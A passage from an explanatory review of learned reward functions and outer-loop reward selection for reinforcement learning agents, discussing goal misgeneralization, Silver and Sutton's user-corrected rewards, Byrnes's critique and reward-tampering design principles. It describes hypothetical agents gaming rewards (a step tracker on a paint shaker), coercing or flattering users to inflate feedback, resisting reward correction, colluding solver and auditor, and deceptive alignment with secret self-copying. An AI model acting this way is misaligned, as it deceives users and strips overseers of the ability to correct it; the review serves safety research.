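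Zheng and colleagues then changed the agents. In one test, they swapped the effects of the left and right actions, and those of the up and down actions. In another, they gave the agent four extra actions for moving diagonally. In a third, they used a Q-learner instead of the actor-critic learner with which the reward had been trained. The learned reward remained useful in all three cases. A competing method, which carries over a trained policy instead of a reward, did better in the original setting but poorly when the actions were swapped. They explain that the reward captures "what to do" and the policy "how to do" it. The reward depends on where the agent ends up, so it still applies when a different action leads there.

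This is compatible with Metoyer's result because the two studies changed different things. Zheng and colleagues changed the learner and its controls but kept the room, the objects and the ranges of their values, so reaching the best object still served the outer objective. Metoyer's reset broke the connection between the rewarded events and progress on the task. A selected reward can keep working after considerable change as long as that connection holds. The new learners also had limitations fairly similar to the old ones, so the experiment does not show how a reward selected for weak learners would affect a far more capable one.

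Even in the 2020 experiments, the learned reward reflected regularities that another environment might lack. In a variant where the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, the reward began to penalize the agent's current favourite shortly before each swap. This helped agents adapt quickly, but if the values never changed, the same penalty would presumably only discourage good behaviour.

### When the reward is right and the goal is not

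Even if a reward remains appropriate in a new environment, the agent may have learned to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal.

Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. The reward function was correct throughout, because it rewarded only reaching the coin. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests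 as keys. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents learned to seek the coin anywhere after training with it in the rightmost 20% of the level. But these figures don't show how much variety is enough in general. In a maze where agents looked for cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agents stopped relying on its location.

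### Goals left over from an earlier reward

The outer loop sometimes changes the reward while the same agent keeps learning, as in the 2018 gradient method. The agent might then keep goals it acquired from the old reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this possibility with rewards they wrote by hand.

Their agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained for three million steps on one goal and then three million on another. The main analysis covered 108 agents. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs to see which object it reached first.

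The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between two goals in training. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, they were right in 89.73% of cases.

Early goals often persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the cross did. When the two goals shared a feature, the old goal also interfered with the new one. Training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened the agent's preference for red but produced a much weaker preference for crosses than training on the red cross alone.

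Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, let that level be 1.4, let all features start at 0, and let them rise at the same rate:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
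| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

At the start of the second stage, red already supplies half of the required value, so the cross gains only half as much as it otherwise would. The mazes in that stage contain no diamonds, so nothing lowers the diamond's value.

The full model also allows some features to have more influence than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. By one measure, it predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last goal and 87% for a version that used both goals but ignored their order. Across all the agents, then, the order of training mattered much less than which goals it included.

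If these results carry over to learned rewards, an outer loop that improves its reward halfway through training may not fully correct the agent. Even if the final reward is good, the agent could still pursue some of what an earlier version rewarded. Starting a new agent with the final reward would avoid this, as the forager search did for every candidate reward. The evidence is preliminary because Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, used one kind of network and one learning algorithm, and tested only mazes.

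### From grid worlds to large models

None of these studies tested a large language model. Brown and Young's networks have 4.8 million parameters that start at random values, whereas a language model has already learned much from text before it is trained with rewards. The experiments show that certain failures are possible and, in some cases, how they come about, but not how often a large model would fail in the same way.

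Some of the findings probably depend on the type of network. An object's shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than its colour, which matches a known tendency of the image-processing networks they used. There is no reason to expect the same ranking in a model that reads text.

It is unclear whether the reset would be more or less of a problem for a more capable model. Metoyer's agents got stuck because they explored almost at random, and a better learner might learn to press the button once and then solve the task. But if the reward has no upper limit, a better learner could gain much more by continuing to tamper. Metoyer cites Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, and Denison and colleagues, who found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards could go on to tamper with their own reward.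 The second finding is more direct evidence about language models than any grid-world result.

Brown and Young studied the persistence of early goals because it may be relevant to language models, which developers train in several stages. Researchers could test for it directly by training one language model on a learned reward that they revise partway through, and another only on the revised reward. They would then compare the two models in situations where the original and revised rewards favour different answers.

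## How much control does choosing the outer objective give a designer?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose using an outer objective to keep very capable agents under control. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and suggest that users could steer these agents by correcting a learned reward over time.

### A reward that users keep correcting

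Most language models are trained on human judgements of their answers. Silver and Sutton object that if an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, she cannot reward advice that is better than she realizes. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. No single signal suits every user, so they propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for someone learning Spanish.

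The user also says how satisfied she is, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals at the lower level. They add in a footnote that the feedback can be viewed as the agent's overall objective, and the learned reward as an intrinsic reward that serves it. User feedback then plays the same role as the forager's meal count.

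Suppose a fitness coach has the reward

r = (thousands of steps) + w × (hours of sleep)

A hard training plan leads to 15,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep a day, and a moderate plan to 9,000 steps and 8 hours. If w is 1, the hard plan scores 21 and the moderate plan 17, so the coach recommends the hard one. The user reports that she is exhausted, and the outer loop raises w. Once w exceeds 3, the coach recommends the moderate plan.

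Silver and Sutton count this kind of correction as a safety benefit. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system, but acknowledge that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They sketch the proposal and report no experiment. The proposal depends on people being able to intervene, and they concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to do so.

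The proposal gives users much of the control. The designer decides that satisfaction counts and how it changes the reward, but each user decides what to complain about. If a user is delighted with a coach that helps her starve herself, the system meets the outer objective without doing what the designer intended.

### What tuning cannot fix

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that tuning a reward helps only if some available setting is good. He imagines a user pressing "good" and "bad" buttons, and a small learning algorithm that uses the presses to set coefficients on 100 inputs, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. He is not certain that Silver and Sutton have this design in mind. But he argues that if every combination of coefficients would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a sophisticated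 way of choosing between them is no help.

In the fitness coach example, Byrnes suggests that an agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug her if the reward counts that as sleep. If doing both registers 100,000 steps and 12 hours of sleep, that plan beats both honest plans for every positive value of w. The user's feedback can then only change which honest plan comes second.

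Byrnes argues that if her satisfaction were made an input to the reward to fix this, the agent could gain by forcing her to give good feedback, or by changing her so that she gives it willingly. He says the same about the version in the footnote, where feedback is the overall objective.

A small amount of feedback could in principle be enough. If each of the 100 coefficients has ten possible settings, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and 333 perfectly informative yes-or-no answers could single one out. But a user can only respond to differences she notices, and feedback can't find a good combination if none exists.

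Byrnes gives examples to support his claim that all the combinations are dangerous, and invites readers to propose a reward function so that he can explain how an agent would game it. It is reasonable to put the burden on the people proposing the reward, but this does not prove the claim. The claim also concerns agents far more capable than today's. For current systems, Byrnes agrees that the usual cycle of training an agent, checking its behaviour and revising the reward works. He expects it to fail once agents are capable of deceptive alignment, because an agent could behave well until it had secretly copied itself elsewhere, and by then it would be too late to revise the reward.

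One answer to Byrnes is that an agent would be too weak to coerce anyone during the period when its values form, and would receive negative feedback for trying. Byrnes replied in the discussion of his post that a chess program may learn early on that losing its queen is bad, yet a good one still discovers queen sacrifices. But a chess program risks nothing by trying a sacrifice in a practice game. An agent with a strong enough aversion to coercion might never try it, much as people refuse an addictive drug, and so never learn that it brings reward. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a capable agent would keep exploring options it had learned to dislike. Neither side has tested this. Byrnes quotes Silver saying on a podcast that he did not want to claim to have the answers.

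### The designer's other levers

The outer objective is only one of the things a designer chooses. Each of the others gives some control over the result, and each can fail:

| What the designer chooses | What it affects | How it could fail for the fitness coach |
|---|---|---|
| Outer objective | Which rewards the outer loop prefers | Users are happier, but their health gets worse |
| Space of allowed rewards | What the outer loop can find | Every available reward favours the paint shaker |
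| Selection environments | Which differences between rewards affect their scores | Nobody in the trials was injured or ill |
| Agent's learning rule | How closely the agent's goals come to match the reward | The agent learns to exploit errors in the reward, or keeps goals it picked up early |
| Inspection of the reward | Which faults people can remove before training | The formula looks sensible and does not mention paint shakers |
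| Whether the outer loop keeps running | Whether anyone can correct the reward later | A frozen reward goes out of date, or the agent influences the feedback |

The designer's means of control also limit each other. Enlarging the space of rewards makes it more likely to contain a good one, but usually makes the rewards harder to read and the search more likely to find one that does well in the selection environments by chance. Varied selection environments can expose bad rewards, but designers cannot safely let an agent try its most dangerous options just to see which reward would lead it to take them. Inspection shows what a reward favors, but somebody still has to work out how a resourceful agent might obtain it.

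Byrnes has considered the learning rule in the most detail. In *Reward Function Design*, he suggests that designers might keep an agent from adopting its reward's mistakes by stopping some updates to its desires. He thinks stopping all updates at a fixed time would be too crude, but limiting certain kinds in certain situations could help. The agent's goals would then depend more on the order of its experiences and on how it extended its concepts to new situations.

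Byrnes also wants to widen the range of reward functions. Almost every published one depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world, whereas he thinks human social drives also respond to what a person is thinking. A reward that depended on an agent's thoughts might penalize a lie that nobody had caught. But he says nobody yet knows how this part of the human reward function works, so designers cannot simply copy it.

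### Keeping the principal's values apart from the agents' rewards

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, built a system in which the outer objective is explicit and a program learns which rewards serve it. The person or organization overseeing training, whom they call the principal, assigns a value to each possible outcome when one agent, the solver, attempts a problem and another, the auditor, may flag its answer as wrong:

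| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, flagged | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, not flagged | −1.0 |

The agents learn from a separate set of rewards, which the outer loop changes in order to raise the average value to the principal.

In Agarwal and colleagues' toy example, both agents are small neural networks and each problem is just a level of difficulty. The solver receives a noisy estimate of its chance of success and decides whether to attempt the problem. If it does, the auditor gets the same estimate and decides whether to flag the answer. After the agents have trained on one set of rewards for a while, the program stops training, measures the principal's value on new problems and picks the next set of rewards from a fixed list. One way to pick is Thompson sampling, in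 which the program keeps an uncertain estimate of how good each set is, draws a random score from each estimate and chooses the set with the highest score. Sets it has rarely tried have more variable scores, so it keeps exploring them. All the selection methods they compared eventually reached a similar value, but Thompson sampling reached it early.

They change the rewards over time because fixed ones can leave the agents chasing each other. Their analysis uses a simpler game in which the solver's answer is either good or bad. The solver receives r₊ for a good answer or an unaudited one, and r₋ if an audit finds a bad answer. It also gains Ω from a bad answer that sounds persuasive, a bias that earlier training is assumed to have left behind. If the auditor checks a share q of the answers, a good answer pays better when

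q (r₊ − r₋) > Ω

The auditor earns c for catching a bad answer, loses f for a false alarm and pays k for every audit. If a share p of the answers is good, auditing pays when

p (c + f) < c − k

Suppose r₊ = 1, r₋ = −1, Ω = 0.5, c = 1, f = 1 and k = 0.2. The solver does better by giving good answers when the auditor checks more than 25% of them, and the auditor does better by checking only when fewer than 40% of answers are good. The incentives therefore cycle, much like the two numbers in the earlier example. Once good answers are common, the auditor has a reason to stop checking, and then the solver has a reason to give bad answers again.

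The only point of balance is 40% good answers and 25% audits. Increasing the solver's penalty from −1 to −3 halves the share of audits to 12.5%, because less checking is enough to deter the solver, but it does not raise the share of good answers. To raise that share, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. Setting c = 3, for example, raises it to 70%. The agents may not settle at the point of balance, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards to hold the agents near the state the principal wants, with good answers and few audits.

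They then used language models with 7 billion parameters for both roles. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained, and the auditor wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or abstained. Reference tests determined whether the program was correct. Over 80 outer rounds, they used Thompson sampling to choose among eight sets of rewards.

On held-out problems, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 0.619 to 0.286. Two comparison systems with fixed rewards finished at 0.598 and 0.608, and a solver trained without an auditor finished at 0.622. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the share was 0.568, compared with 0.840 under the simpler fixed reward. But the solver also abstained much more often there. It solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained on that fixed reward, and its value to the principal was lower than even the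 original model's. The outer loop improved its objective only on problems like those used to measure it. Each method was trained only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues say that abstaining is preferable to a wrong attempt, but their table of values gives 0.5 to a wrong attempt that the auditor flags and only 0.1 to abstaining. A solver that always wrote faulty code, paired with an auditor that always flagged it, would average 0.5. A solver that was right 70% of the time, paired with an auditor that never flagged anything, would average only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The results do not suggest that the agents colluded like this, but an outer loop with a wider choice of rewards might favour it. Writing the principal's values down separately at least makes such a mistake easy to find and correct.

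### Several requirements instead of one score

Any single average lets an improvement in one respect offset a failure in another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose many separate requirements, which they call proxies. Each consists of a measure of error, a range of situations in which to apply it, and the highest acceptable average error. They aim to minimize the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random.

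For example, a self-driving car might have to keep its error in imitating human drivers below 0.20 on ordinary roads, and its probability of a collision below 0.01 in hazardous situations:

| System | Imitation error | Collision probability | Average of the two | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | One |
| B | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.0975 | Both |

System A has the better average, but only system B is acceptable. Once a system has met the imitation requirement, it gets no further credit for imitating people more closely.

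Designers can also keep some requirements out of training and use them to test the system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many requirements such a test needs. For example, suppose errors range from 0 to 1 and a system violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1. If designers draw 120 new requirements at random and try 35 new examples of each, the system has at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

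This guarantee applies to a system that was finished before the test. If designers revise a system after it fails and retest it on the same requirements, a pass means less, for the same reason that the highest scores in Metoyer's search did not last. An outer loop that keeps running would therefore need new requirements continually.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method with an outer loop, called proxy-boosting. Each round trains a model on a weighted mixture of requirements and then multiplies each requirement's weight by e^(ηv), where v is the model's error on that requirement minus the allowed limit and η is a step size. For example, suppose two requirements have equal weights and η = 0.5. If the model's error is 0.2 above the limit on the first and 0.2 below it on the second, their weights in the next round are 55% and 45%. The final system keeps all the models and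 chooses one at random for each use.

They prove that this system meets every training requirement, provided that some possible model meets them all by some margin and that training reliably finds a good model for each set of weights. The first condition resembles Byrnes's point about rewards, since reweighting can't help if no possible model is acceptable. The guarantee covers only the average over the models. If nine out of ten never crash and the tenth crashes in 5% of hazardous situations, the average is 0.5%, which is within the 1% limit.

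The fitness coach's designer could require the tracker's readings to agree with the user's own account of her day, and no number of extra steps would make up for violating that requirement. But someone has to think of it, or of one similar enough that meeting it leads the agent to leave the tracker alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when an agent that meets its training requirements will also meet others, and how to choose requirements that represent what people want. They suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the system it is testing.

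### Freezing the reward or continuing to correct it

When a designer stops the outer loop and keeps the reward, the outer objective no longer has any influence, and the reward reflects what scored well at the time. If the coach's user injures her knee, a frozen reward still favours 9,000 steps a day, although the original criterion, her satisfaction, would now favour rest.

Freezing the reward also has advantages. Designers can test a fixed reward, compare it across many agents and trace a failure to a particular version, and later feedback can't corrupt it. A coach whose reward keeps updating from user ratings might gradually learn to recommend whatever is pleasant, because users give lower ratings on days when they have to exercise.

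Continuing to correct the reward works only if someone notices a fault in time. An agent that makes 1,000 trades a day under a monthly review could make about 30,000 trades on a faulty reward before anyone changed it. The new reward also has to change what the agent does, and Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest that an agent can keep some goals it learned earlier.

Designers can also correct a reward too often. Agarwal and colleagues hold each set of rewards constant while their agents adapt to it, because otherwise each set's measured value would partly reflect the previous set. With the same total computation, they got better results by changing the rewards fewer times and training more between changes. This favours freezing the reward between scheduled revisions and testing each new version before any agent learns from it.

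### When the system can influence its evaluator

A learned reward needs a trustworthy evaluator until it is frozen. If correction continues instead, the evaluator must remain trustworthy even when the system may be able to influence the evaluation. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a user's feedback is informative because she experiences the results of the agent's actions, which also gives the agent many ways to affect her.

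Influence of this kind can arise even if no agent plans it or knows that an outer loop exists. Suppose the outer loop compares two rewards for the fitness coach. Agents trained on the first give sound advice and get an average user rating of 3.8 out of 5. Agents trained on the second flatter the user, ask for a rating only after a good day, and average 4.4. The outer loop keeps the second reward. Selection favours rewards that lead to influence whenever influencing the evaluator raises the score more than doing the job better would.

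*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) classifies the ways a reinforcement learning agent can become misaligned and describes ways to remove each cause. One form of misalignment is wireheading, in which the agent takes control of its own reward signal. Everitt and others later developed design principles for preventing reward tampering. One is that an agent should judge its plans by its current reward function, not by the one it would have after carrying them out. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step for 100 steps, or 70 in total. An agent could instead spend one step replacing its reward function with one that always returns 1, and collect 99. But by its current function, that plan is worth at most 0.7 × 99 = 69.3, so the agent has no reason to make the change.

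This principle does not protect the inputs to the reward function. If the agent pressures a user into always reporting complete satisfaction, its current function will still return 99. Metoyer's agents likewise gained from a reset that changed the inputs to their reward but not its formula.

Another principle allows the agent to learn what people want but not to push the answer in a particular direction. Suppose the coach assigns equal probability to a user wanting to lose weight and wanting to build strength. If it asks her, it will find out which, but its estimate of the probability that she wants strength, averaged over the answers she might give, is still 50%. If it talks her into saying "strength" because that is easier to deliver, the estimate rises to nearly 100% whatever she wanted. To satisfy this principle, the system has to give no weight to answers it brought about, which requires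 a good model of how its behaviour affects what people say.

Judging plans by the current reward function also makes correction harder. Suppose an agent can earn 10 a day for ten days under its current function, but the designers intend to replace that function after five. The current function gives a total of 100 if the agent prevents the change and only 50 if the agent allows it, since the agent's later actions will serve the new function. In a variant of the principle, the agent plans as if no correction were coming, so it expects 100 either way and gains nothing by interfering. However, it also prepares badly for corrections, and may start a job that it will abandon when its reward changes.

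These principles concern what an agent has reason to do, so they don't stop an outer loop from selecting rewards that happen to produce flattering agents. To keep correcting the system, the outer loop also needs an evaluator whose verdict the system can't control, because the loop responds only to that verdict. If the system controls the verdict, its score will be high however badly it behaves, and nothing will prompt the loop to change the reward. Adding another outer loop to revise the evaluator would not help if that loop got its information through the same channel.

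It is easiest to keep an agent from influencing its evaluator when a program can measure success. Neither of Agarwal and colleagues' agents writes the reference tests, and the agent in Li and colleagues' ARBO cannot alter the program that scores its rewards. A user's wellbeing is harder to measure independently of the agent. Designers could collect ratings through a channel the agent cannot read or write to, ask doctors who have never dealt with it, or compare what users say with later medical results. But a doctor who relies on the user's account may still be hearing what the agent persuaded the user to believe, and medical results may arrive only after months of bad advice. A safeguard that works against one agent may fail against a more capable one, so designers would have to retest it before each increase in capability.
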